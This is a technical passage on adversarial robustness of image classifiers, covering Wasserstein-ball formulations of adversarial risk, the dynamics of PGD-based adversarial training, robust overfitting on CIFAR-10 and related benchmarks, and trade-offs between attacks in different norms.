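The trade-off between clean and robust risk depends on how the budget measures change. Pydi and Jog proved that for two spherical normal classes and an ℓ2 budget, the best clean classifier is also the most robust one until the budget reaches half the distance between the class means, which is 2.83 in the running example. An ℓ2 attacker has to divide one budget among all 401 features, whereas an ℓ∞ attacker can change each one by the full amount, which does severe damage to a classifier that adds up many weak signals. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, found the same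 pattern for linear classifiers and a $W_2$ ball. The trade-off disappeared when they measured changes in ℓ2 and the noise was equal in all directions, but in general it remained.

### Whether the equality is only a restatement

One could object that the $W_\infty$ equality only describes adversarial training in new words. Finding the worst distribution for a given network requires finding the worst change to each image, which PGD already attempts. A network with zero robust accuracy still has zero under the new description, and nothing in the proof is about neural networks.

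This is right as far as measuring a single classifier goes. The equality is more useful for questions about all classifiers, because one well-chosen member of the ball limits every one of them, as in the running example. Pydi and Jog proved an exact limit of this kind. If two classes are equally common and their inputs follow $p_0$ and $p_1$, the lowest robust error that any classifier can achieve is

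$$R^*_\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - D_\varepsilon(p_0, p_1)\big), \qquad D_\varepsilon(p_0, p_1) = \min_{\pi} \Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[\|x - x'\| > 2\varepsilon\big]$$

Here the plan $\pi$ pairs the inputs of one class with those of the other. If two paired inputs are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, the attacker can move both to the midpoint, where a classifier must get one of them wrong. In the running example, the best pairing puts 7.2% of the pairs within this distance, and half of that is the 3.6% error of the strong-feature classifier. The proof uses Strassen's theorem, a classical result about transport plans. Pydi and Jog also calculated the limit for CIFAR-10, MNIST and two other image datasets. They obtained values above zero, so in those settings no classifier can label the whole training set correctly under attack.

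Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, apply the $W_\infty$ ball to representations, the features that one part of a network passes on to a final classifier. Let $I_{\min}$ be the mutual information between input and representation on the worst distribution in the ball, that is, how much the representation still reveals about the input there. For $K$ equally common classes, any classifier that uses the representation has a robust error of at least

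$$1 - \frac{I_{\min} + \log 2}{\log K}$$

With ten classes and an $I_{\min}$ of 1 nat (about 1.4 bits), robust error is at least 26%, however good the final classifier is. Zhu and colleagues also developed a training method that needs no labels and is designed to produce representations with a high $I_{\min}$. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it made the resulting classifiers more robust.

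Replacing the $W_\infty$ ball with a ball in another distance yields different attackers and different training methods.

### An attacker with an average budget

When $p$ is finite, the budget limits an average of the distances that inputs move instead of each distance, so the attacker can leave some inputs alone and move others far. The distance $W_p$ is never larger than $W_\infty$, so the $W_p$ ball contains the $W_\infty$ ball of the same radius, and the worst-case risk over the $W_p$ ball is at least as high.

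*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) describes the attacker's problem under the 0-or-1 loss as moving as much probability as possible onto misclassified inputs. The best strategy is to start with the correctly classified inputs closest to the decision boundary, because they need to move the least.

Consider the strong-feature classifier under a $W_1$ budget of 0.2. Flipping its answer on a correctly labelled input costs $z = y x_1$, the distance to the boundary, and $z$ follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. The attacker moves every input with $z$ between 0 and some cutoff $t$, which the budget determines:

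$$\int_0^t z\,\varphi(z - 2)\,dz = 0.2$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The solution is $t \approx 1.35$. The attacker moves 23% of the inputs by an average of 0.85 and leaves the rest unchanged. Accuracy falls to 74%, compared with 96.4% when the limit of 0.2 applies to each input separately. The same calculation with squared distances gives the result for $W_2$.

| Classifier | Clean data | $W_\infty$ budget of 0.2 | $W_2$ budget of 0.2 | $W_1$ budget of 0.2 |
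|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 44.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Strong feature only | 97.7% | 96.4% | 86.5% | 74.3% |

The original classifier fails completely under the $W_1$ budget because inputs are on average only 0.19 from its boundary in ℓ∞, so the attacker can move every input across it without exceeding the budget.

For a neural network, the distances to the boundary are unknown. The 2023 paper by Bai and colleagues estimates the best use of the budget from gradients instead. For a small radius $\delta$, the worst average loss in the $W_p$ ball is approximately

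$$\mathbb{E}_P[L] + \delta\,\Upsilon, \qquad \Upsilon = \big(\mathbb{E}_P\,\|\nabla_x L\|_*^{\,q}\big)^{1/q}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of absolute entries if the budget uses ℓ∞. With $p = \infty$, the attack that achieves this increase moves every image by the full $\delta$, which is FGSM, and repeating it in small steps gives PGD. With $p = 2$, it moves each image in proportion to the size of its gradient. The multi-step version also uses a loss that is flat wherever the network is already wrong, so that the attacker wastes no budget on those images.

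An average budget is not always a realistic model of an attacker. Under a $W_2$ budget of 8/255, an attacker can change a quarter of all images by 16/255 each, or replace one image in a thousand with something unrecognisable. Larger changes are more likely to change an image's true label. Khim and Loh add that protection against finite-$p$ balls can be needlessly cautious. Their own bound for linear classifiers contains a penalty of $\varepsilon$ times the size of the weights, multiplied by the share of attacked training examples that the classifier does not classify correctly by a clear margin. The corresponding Wasserstein bound includes the full penalty even if that share is close to zero.

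### Charging the attacker for distance

Searching over all distributions in a ball looks hopeless, but for finite $p$ there is an equivalent problem that treats each example separately. Instead of giving the attacker a budget, it sets a price $\lambda$ for distance:

$$\max_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\Big[\max_{z'}\big(\ell(z') - \lambda\, d(z, z')^p\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

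This is the dual problem. In the running example with $W_1$, the attacker gains 1 for each error and incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance, so it moves an input only if that input is within $1/\lambda$ of the boundary. When $\lambda = 0.74$, that distance is 1.35 and the attacker uses exactly its budget of 0.2.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made this practical for neural networks by fixing the price, which they call $\gamma$, and minimising the penalised loss. With half the squared ℓ2 distance as the cost, the problem is

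$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'}\Big(\ell(\theta; x', y) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|x' - x\|_2^2\Big)\Big]$$

Training alternates between attacking the images and updating the network:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. From each image $x$, take several gradient steps that increase the penalised loss, and call the end point $\hat{x}$.
3. Update the parameters $\theta$ with the gradient of the ordinary loss at $\hat{x}$, keeping the original label.

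The procedure resembles adversarial training with PGD, but it uses a penalty to pull each image back towards its starting point instead of a projection to enforce a hard limit. The penalty can make the inner maximisation easy. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and $\gamma$ is larger than $L$, the penalty curves down more steeply than the loss can curve up. The penalised loss then has a single peak that gradient steps are sure to find, whereas PGD on an ordinary network is not guaranteed to find the maximum.

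The dual also turns the result into a certificate. Any fixed price gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so for every distribution $Q$ whose average transport cost from $P$ is at most $r$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \gamma r + \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{x'}\Big(\ell(\theta; x', y) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|x' - x\|_2^2\Big)\Big]$$

The bound covers every attack with that average cost, including untried ones. In practice, the learner estimates the right-hand side from training data, which adds a statistical error.

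Sinha and colleagues' guarantee covers only "moderate levels of robustness" for smooth losses. At the maximum of the penalised loss, the image has moved by the length of the loss gradient divided by $\gamma$, so the large penalty that makes the problem easy also keeps the perturbation small. Networks built from the common function $\max(0, u)$ do not meet the smoothness condition, because their gradient jumps at kinks. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, that a fixed penalty may be right for some budget but is not guaranteed to be close to right for the budget the learner intended.

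Researchers are still developing the penalised form. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) replaces the separate search for each image with a second neural network that learns the attacker's whole transport map. The map is the gradient of a convex function, so re-pairing its starting points and end points cannot lower the total squared distance, a property that any optimal plan for squared distance must have. The paper tests the method on CIFAR-10 and control problems, but does not try to compete with the most robust training pipelines.

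### Wasserstein adversarial training on CIFAR-10

The 2025 paper by Bai and colleagues avoids having to choose a transport penalty by using the gradient-based attack from 2023. It builds on TRADES, a variant of adversarial training whose loss is the ordinary loss on clean images plus a term that penalises differences between the network's outputs on an image and on its attacked version. Bai and colleagues let the attacker choose the attacked versions from a $W_2$ ball instead of a $W_\infty$ ball.

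An average budget is hard to enforce in training because how far one image may move depends on all the others, and each training step uses only a small batch. Their method estimates $\Upsilon$ from a random tenth of the training set and divides the budget among batches according to the size of their gradients, so batches of more vulnerable images get a larger share.

Training from scratch this way would take a lot of computation, so they took five networks that were already robust and trained them for at most 20 more epochs (passes through the data), using only the original CIFAR-10 images. The table shows accuracy before and after this extra training, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 for both kinds of attack.

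| Data used to train the original network | Clean images | $W_\infty$ attack | $W_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2019 network) | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 only (2024 network) | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 and extra photographs | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 and 20 million synthetic images (first network) | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
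| CIFAR-10 and 20 million synthetic images (second network) | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

Before the extra training, the $W_2$ attack lowered these networks' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points more than the $W_\infty$ attack did, so an attacker with an average budget is much stronger in practice too. Accuracy against the $W_2$ attack then rose by 1 to 10 points for all five networks. All five became less accurate on clean images, and the three that had originally trained on extra data also lost some robustness to the $W_\infty$ attack. Bai and colleagues suggest that training from scratch against both attackers might avoid that loss, but they did not try it.

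The size of the improvement is uncertain. The attack used to measure $W_2$ accuracy closely resembles the one used in training, and the evaluation included nothing as varied as AutoAttack. For the two networks trained only on CIFAR-10, robustness to the ordinary attack also rose, so part of the gain may come from further training. A comparison with 20 more epochs of ordinary TRADES would show whether it does.

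### Guarantees from a finite sample

A learner has $n$ training examples rather than the distribution $P$, so in practice the ball is centred on the sample. Some researchers use DRO to guard against sampling error, with a radius that shrinks as $n$ grows. Protection against an attacker requires a radius that stays fixed regardless of $n$, and earlier theory handled this case poorly. Birrell and Shen report that some earlier bounds grow as the radius shrinks and others do not approach zero even with unlimited data.

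Their own bound, from March 2026, has neither problem. Suppose the loss is between 0 and $\beta$ and does not change too abruptly with the input. Let $V(P)$ be the lowest worst-case risk that any model in the class can achieve around $P$, and $V(P_n)$ the same quantity around the sample. Then for any $\eta > 0$,

$$\Pr\big[V(P) - V(P_n) \ge 2D_n + \eta\big] \le e^{-2n\eta^2/\beta^2}$$

and the same holds with the two values swapped. The term $D_n$ measures how varied the models in the class are, and under suitable conditions it shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. A second theorem covers the model that training returns. With high probability, its worst-case risk around $P$ is within $4D_n + \eta$ of the best possible, plus however far training stopped short of the optimum on the sample.

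The results cover ordinary adversarial training as a special case, along with methods that had no earlier guarantee. In one of these, the attacker can change inputs freely within the usual limit and faces a growing penalty beyond it. In another, the attacker also gives more weight to the hardest examples. Earlier experiments had found that both changes improve robustness.

In most of the cases Birrell and Shen work out, $\lambda$ adds about as much to $D_n$ as one or a few extra parameters would. By this measure, learning to be robust needs only slightly more data than ordinary learning. For deep networks, however, the bound is too loose to test that. With 50,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, $\eta$ is only half a percentage point at 95% confidence. But estimating $D_n$ by counting parameters puts $2D_n$ above 100 for a network with a million parameters, although the risk cannot exceed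 1.

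## Adversarial training and its changing training distribution

The Wasserstein ball is fixed, but adversarial training never searches all of it. Each training step attacks a small batch of images and updates the network slightly, which changes what the next attack will produce, so training passes through a long sequence of distributions. In the running example, retraining fully on each new attacked distribution led to a cycle, but taking one small step on each can settle close to the best robust classifier.

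### One training step

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used typical settings for CIFAR-10. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 128 training images.
2. Attack each image with ten PGD steps of size 2/255 against the current network, within a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the ordinary loss on the attacked images, with their original labels.
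4. Move the parameters a short way against this gradient and discard the attacked images.

If $\hat{x}_i$ is the attacked version of $x_i$, $m$ the batch size and $\eta$ the learning rate, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_t; \hat{x}_i, y_i)$$

Tian and Mao point out that this is one step of ordinary gradient descent on a sample from the distribution that the attack currently induces. That distribution changes slightly with each step, and 200 passes through 50,000 training images take about 78,000 steps.

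Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack. According to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), fine-tuning (further training of an existing network) with ten attack steps per image takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why the attacked batch can be treated as fixed

The gradient in step 3 treats the attacked images as constants, although they depend on the network's parameters. A full derivative would seem to require tracking how each attacked image moves when the parameters change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, makes this unnecessary when the attack finds the true maximum. For one example, let

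$$g(\theta, \delta) = \ell(\theta; x + \delta, y), \qquad \varphi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} g(\theta, \delta)$$

If the gradient of $g$ with respect to $\theta$ is continuous and a single change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

A small change in $\theta$ changes the loss at the worst-case perturbation $\delta^*$ and may also shift $\delta^*$ slightly. This shift has no first-order effect on the worst-case loss. If $\delta^*$ is inside the permitted set, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$ is zero there. If $\delta^*$ is on the boundary, it cannot move outwards, and moving it along the boundary does not increase the loss to first order.

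In the running example, the attack lowers the mean score to $\sum_j (w_j \mu_j - \varepsilon |w_j|)$. For a positive weight, the derivative is $\mu_j - \varepsilon$, which is the feature's mean in the attacked data. For a weak feature this is −0.1, so a training step lowers the weight. Once the weight is negative, the attack reverses direction, the feature's mean becomes 0.3, and the next step raises the weight. If the steps are small, the weights on the weak features stay near zero and the classifier remains close to the one that uses only the strong feature.

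Each upward step is about three times as long as a downward one, so the weights are above zero for about three quarters of the steps. Averaged over time, the weak features then have a mean of zero, as they do in the hardest distribution in the ball. With full retraining, the weights jump from one side of zero to the other and never converge.

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) treated adversarial training as a game in which the learner and attacker take turns giving their best response to each other. They proved that this alternation may not converge, even for a linear classifier and a data model that separates robust from non-robust features. The game nevertheless has a unique equilibrium, at which the classifier is provably robust.

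### Ties and weak attacks

Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem to justify adversarial training. They also stated a stronger corollary, that if several changes to an input tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which such a step raises the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

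The running example also contradicts the corollary. If a classifier uses only the strong feature, its other weights are zero, so every change to the weak features is equally good for the attacker. If the attacker raises the weak features' means to $0.3y$, a gradient descent step makes their weights positive. Once the weights are positive, the attacker does better by pushing the means to $-0.1y$, and the classifier is less robust than before. The proof of the corollary relies on the inference that, because moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, moving the opposite way lowers it. This inference can fail at a kink, where the worst change switches, because both directions can raise the loss.

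*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the best direction depends on all the tied solutions. Latorre and colleagues' remedy generates several adversarial versions of each input and combines their gradients. On CIFAR-10, this method was more stable than PGD training and increased robustness faster early in training. But PGD training gave better results for networks with the common ReLU activation and batch normalisation, which Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain.

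A weak attack does more damage in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the resulting gradient can be misleading if the attack stops well short of the maximum, and that practitioners routinely stop it early to save time. Mądry and colleagues argue that a training step still lowers the loss at the adversarial image found. It may not lower the loss at worse images elsewhere in the permitted set.

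A network trained on one-step attacks can fail completely against stronger ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images, and it was 95.1% accurate against FGSM but 0.0% against PGD. The same architecture trained on PGD images was 45.8% accurate against a 20-step PGD attack. The FGSM-trained network had learned its training distribution well, but that distribution was far from the worst case.

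### Data that respond without an attacker

Data can also depend on a model when nobody is attacking it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ leads to the distribution $D(\theta)$, its performative risk is

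$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

Robust risk has the same form, with the attack-induced distribution as $D(\theta)$. But unlike an attacker, the bank's customers are not trying to increase its loss, and this difference affects the result of retraining.

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest risk on the distribution it produces, so that retraining would return the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. The model predicts a probability of $\tfrac12 + \theta x$ for heads, where $x$ is +1 or −1, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + (\mu + s\theta)x$. The number $s$ measures how strongly the prediction influences the coin.

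Suppose $\mu$ and $s$ are both 0.2. Retraining from $\theta = 0$ gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value $\mu/(1-s) = 0.25$. The optimum under squared loss is $\mu/(1-2s) \approx 0.33$. A larger $\theta$ makes the coin more predictable, but retraining misses this benefit because each round fits $\theta$ to the current data as if the data were fixed.

With a worst-case attacker, a stable classifier is always optimal. Suppose $h$ has the lowest risk on its own attack-induced distribution $P'_h$, and let $g$ be any other classifier. Because $P'_h$ is in the $W_\infty$ ball, the robust risk of $g$ is at least its ordinary risk on $P'_h$:

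$$R_{\text{robust}}(g) \;\ge\; R_{P'_h}(g) \;\ge\; R_{P'_h}(h) \;=\; R_{\text{robust}}(h)$$

Reaching a stable point is the harder part. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and the distribution changes little enough when the parameters change slightly. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. The running example violates the last condition because, when the weak weights change from slightly positive to slightly negative, the attacker moves every weak feature by 0.4, which shifts each class by a Euclidean distance of 8.

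Smaller updates can help here too. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm with sublinear regret converges to performative stability. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight, and it is sublinear if the average per round shrinks to zero. Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps has sublinear regret when the loss is convex in the parameters, as it is for logistic regression. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters, so this guarantee does not cover deep network training.

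### Learning to be robust from few examples

In practice, a learner has a fixed set of training images and generates new attacks on them at every step. After the first pass, the attacked training images are no longer a fair sample from the attack-induced distribution, because the network has already adapted to the underlying images.

In the running example, suppose the learner estimates the feature means from 100 labelled examples and then applies the robust solution, which subtracts 0.2 from each mean and drops any feature whose result is negative. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. By chance, about 63 of the 400 weak features have estimated means above 0.2, so they get positive weights.

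| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| What the estimated means imply | – | 97.0% |
| Actual result with 100 examples | 98.2% | 93.9% |
| Best robust classifier | 97.7% | 96.4% |

Sampling error makes this classifier less robust but slightly more accurate on clean data, because the extra weights carry some information about the label. With 1,000 examples, the extra weights almost disappear.

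Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that the extra data needed for robustness can grow with the number of features $d$. In their Gaussian model, an input is the label, +1 or −1, times a fixed vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, plus normal noise. The noise in each feature has standard deviation $\sigma$, which can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. One labelled example is enough for a clean error below 1% in any dimension, but low robust error under a fixed ℓ∞ budget needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, with any learning algorithm.

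A simple learner shows where the square root comes from. Multiply each training input by its label, and use the average as the weights. If each entry of the fixed vector is +1 or −1, each weight is +1 or −1 plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ examples. On clean inputs, much of the noise cancels when the classifier adds up the features. But the attack subtracts $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and absolute values cannot cancel. When noise dominates the weights, this penalty is about $0.8\,\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, while the mean clean score is about $d$. The attacker therefore wins unless

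$$n \gtrsim 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \propto \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

With 3,072 features, a noise level of 4.8 and a budget of 0.25, training on one example gives a clean error of about 1% and a robust error of about 48%. Training on five examples brings the robust error below 1%. Five examples is still very little data, but the number needed eventually grows tenfold when the dimension increases a hundredfold. Photographs do not follow spherical normal distributions, so the theorem shows only that such a gap can exist, not how large it is for CIFAR-10.

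Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, showed that for a class of visible changes to images, adversarial training improved robust accuracy when there was enough data but could lower it when data were scarce.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary deep networks usually keep improving on test data, or at least do not get much worse, if training continues after they fit the whole training set. Rice and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks can get much worse. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues for 200 passes through the data, dividing the learning rate by ten after passes 100 and 150. Robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while robust training error kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried.

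| Dataset and budget | Robust test error, best → end | Clean test error at the same two points |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 39.0% → 45.6% | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 43.2% → 51.4% | 13.9% → 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 28.4% → 31.1% | 11.3% → 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.9% → 78.6% | 47.3% → 45.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.7% → 85.5% | 37.0% → 50.5% |

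For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a robust network that others had released. In the other rows, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose, as in the small example with 100 training points, so someone tracking only clean test error would have seen no reason to stop training.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the network as it was when its robust error on held-out images was lowest. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to do this. When they used those images to choose the stopping point for a smaller network, its robust test error was 46.9%, almost the same as the lowest in the run, 46.7%.

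Early stopping also changed how much progress the field appeared to have made. TRADES had reported a robust error of 43.4%, which looked like a large improvement on plain PGD training. But with early stopping, plain PGD training reached 42.3% on the same architecture and against the same attack. The TRADES result had itself depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

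Other standard remedies did no better. Penalties on large weights, masking out parts of images and blending pairs of images all left a final robust error between 48.8% and 55.2% on the smaller network. Wider networks had lower robust error but also overfitted.

In robust overfitting, a network withstands the training attack on its training images but fails against the same attack on test images. This differs from the failure caused by a training attack that is too weak. A network that has adapted to FGSM fails against PGD even on its training images, so testing those images with a stronger attack exposes the problem.

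### Fresh networks on frozen distributions

Tian and Mao asked whether the changing training distribution contributes to robust overfitting. They ran adversarial training and saved the network at a series of checkpoints. They then attacked every training and test image against each saved network and kept the resulting images fixed. For each checkpoint, they trained a new network from a random start on the fixed training images, using standard training, and measured its error on the fixed test images. They did not attack the new network, so its error measures how hard the fixed distribution is to learn, not the network's robustness.

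On CIFAR-10, the new networks' test error rose from 3.6% at the 80th checkpoint to 23.89% at the 120th. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 48.99%. Both increases coincided with the start of robust overfitting in the original run. The 3.6% error on CIFAR-10 is close to the 4% error of ordinary training on clean images, so at the 80th checkpoint the attacked images were no harder to learn than unaltered ones. On a reduced ImageNet with ten classes, robust overfitting began earlier, and test error also rose earlier, from 21.65% at the 20th checkpoint to 38.52% at the 60th.

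Two further comparisons support the link. On MNIST, adversarial training produced no robust overfitting, and the new networks' error stayed low throughout training. On CIFAR-10, Tian and Mao varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. Stronger decay reduced both the robust generalisation gap and the new networks' error, and weaker decay increased both.

To explain why some frozen distributions are harder, they defined the local dispersion of an attack. Take an image $x$, add two independent draws of small uniform noise, $\rho$ and $\rho'$, and attack both noisy copies. If $Q_t$ is the attack at checkpoint $t$, the local dispersion is the average squared distance between the results:

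$$\gamma_t(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho, \rho'}\,\big\|Q_t(x + \rho, y) - Q_t(x + \rho', y)\big\|_2^2$$

If the dispersion is low, the attack sends similar images to similar places, so an attacked training image is a good guide to an attacked test image nearby. For a loss that lies between 0 and $B$ and changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, Tian and Mao prove that with probability at least $1 - \tau$, the generalisation gap on the frozen distribution is at most

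$$\frac{2\beta}{\sqrt{m}}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\gamma_t]} + \frac{2\beta\varepsilon\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{2B}{\sqrt{m}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\tau)}{2}} + 1\right)$$

where $m$ is now the number of training examples and $d$ the number of pixel values. Only the first term depends on the attack. When they estimated the dispersion on test images, using 250 pairs of noisy copies per image, it rose during training along with the new networks' error. Meanwhile the attacks moved images less far from their starting points, but in more varied directions. Tian and Mao suspect that the decision boundary becomes more intricate as the network fits its attacked training images, so that neighbouring images get pushed in different directions.

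The bound predicts the direction of the effect but probably not its size. Both attacked copies stay within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ at every pixel value, so $\gamma_t$ cannot exceed $2d\varepsilon^2$, and the first term is at most 1.4 times the second. Even if dispersion rose from zero to its maximum, the bound would grow less than 2.5-fold, whereas the measured error on CIFAR-10 grew more than sixfold. Something else, such as how steeply the new networks' loss changes, would have to explain the rest.

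### What causes the overfitting

These experiments show a correlation, and overfitting could cause the harder distributions rather than result from them. Overfitting could make the decision boundary intricate, which would scatter the attacks. The weight-decay experiment does not settle this, because weight decay could reduce overfitting first, and the dispersion could fall as a consequence.

The frozen training and test sets may not be independent samples from one distribution, as Tian and Mao assume, because the saved network had trained on the images in only the training set. Late in training, it withstands attacks on nearly all its training images but fails on many test images, so the attack may alter the two sets differently. The saved network's overfitting would then cause a distribution shift between the new network's training and test data. One could check this by splitting the held-out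 images in half, attacking both halves against the saved network, then training the new network on one half and testing it on the other.

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2022) offers a rival explanation, starting from the fact that deep networks can fit an entire training set even when its labels are random. As Tian and Mao summarise it, robust overfitting comes from memorisation together with label noise, because some attacked images no longer match their labels and a network that keeps training will eventually fit those labels too. This agrees with Nakkiran's result on an artificial dataset, where the network lost its robustness once it had fitted the wrong labels.

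The evidence for this explanation is not decisive either. Tian and Mao cite an argument that it conflicts with another proposal, because under one of them robust overfitting comes from fitting examples with high adversarial loss, and under the other it comes from examples with low loss. They also note that remedies based on each theory lower robust test error by only a few percentage points, which may mean that robust overfitting has several causes.

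### Extra and generated data

If the problem is a shortage of examples, more data should help, even without labels. In the Gaussian model, one labelled example is enough to train a classifier that is right 99% of the time on clean inputs. That classifier can then label more inputs for the robust learner to train on. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that this removes the need for extra labels in that model.

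Rice and colleagues tried the same approach on CIFAR-10, using 500,000 additional photographs labelled by a standard classifier. With early stopping, the extra photographs reduced robust test error from 46.9% to 40.2%. No other method they tested clearly improved on early stopping alone. When they used the extra photographs without early stopping, robust test error fluctuated widely from one pass to the next and averaged 47.1%.

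Later work often replaced the extra photographs with synthetic ones from a generative model. Even a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 can turn the original 50,000 photographs into millions of plausible variations, so the classifier no longer trains on the same images hundreds of times and has less opportunity to memorise them. These variations add no information beyond the original photographs, and they contain the generator's errors. Among the networks that Bai and colleagues used as starting points in 2025, those trained with synthetic images were more than ten percentage points more robust to the ordinary attack than those trained on CIFAR-10 alone, though the networks also differed in other ways.

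In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks to measure how much more such data could achieve. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robustness from network size, the number of training images and the quality of the synthetic images. Earlier record holders had used their training computation inefficiently, and the team beat the previous record with 20% less by allocating it better. Their largest training run reached the 73.71% mentioned earlier. But the formulas predicted that robust accuracy would grow slowly and level off near 90%. The team estimated that human accuracy would level off at about the same point, because some attacked images no longer show the labelled class.

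Progress since then has been small. In Bunzel's July 2026 comparison, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 75.28%, though the newest models included date from 2024, so more recent improvements could be missing. The leading model misclassifies 6.4% of clean images, against 0.5% for the best ordinary model. The smallest loss of clean accuracy among the 98 models is 4.27 percentage points, for a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. The loss is larger on harder datasets. The ten most robust models trail the best ordinary model in clean accuracy by an average of 13 points on ImageNet and 21 points on CIFAR-100.

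## Attacks and data that were absent from training

Most benchmarks measure robust accuracy under the threat model used in training, on images from the clean distribution. Once the network is deployed, an attacker may use a different norm, a larger perturbation budget or a change of colour, and the images may come from a new camera. Each of these changes gives the network inputs from a distribution that adversarial training never produced.

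### From one attack to another

An attack's norm, its budget, the loss it maximises and the way it searches all affect where it moves an image.

Attack budgets in two different norms can each allow changes that the other rules out, as the standard CIFAR-10 budgets do. The running example shows how this affects a classifier's accuracy when the attacker has either an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 or an ℓ2 budget of 1. Against a linear classifier, the best ℓ2 attack moves each input straight towards the boundary, so accuracy is $\Phi(m/\sigma - 1)$, where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the score times the label.

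| Classifier | Clean data | ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 | ℓ2 budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 44.4% | 96.6% |
| Strong feature only | 97.7% | 96.4% | 84.1% |
| Compromise | 99.1% | 91.3% | 91.3% |

The compromise reduces the weight of each weak feature, relative to the strong one, to about a fifth of its original value. No linear classifier does better against an attacker who may use either norm, but the compromise is about five percentage points worse against each attack than the classifier specialised for that attack. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found such trade-offs in theory and in neural networks.

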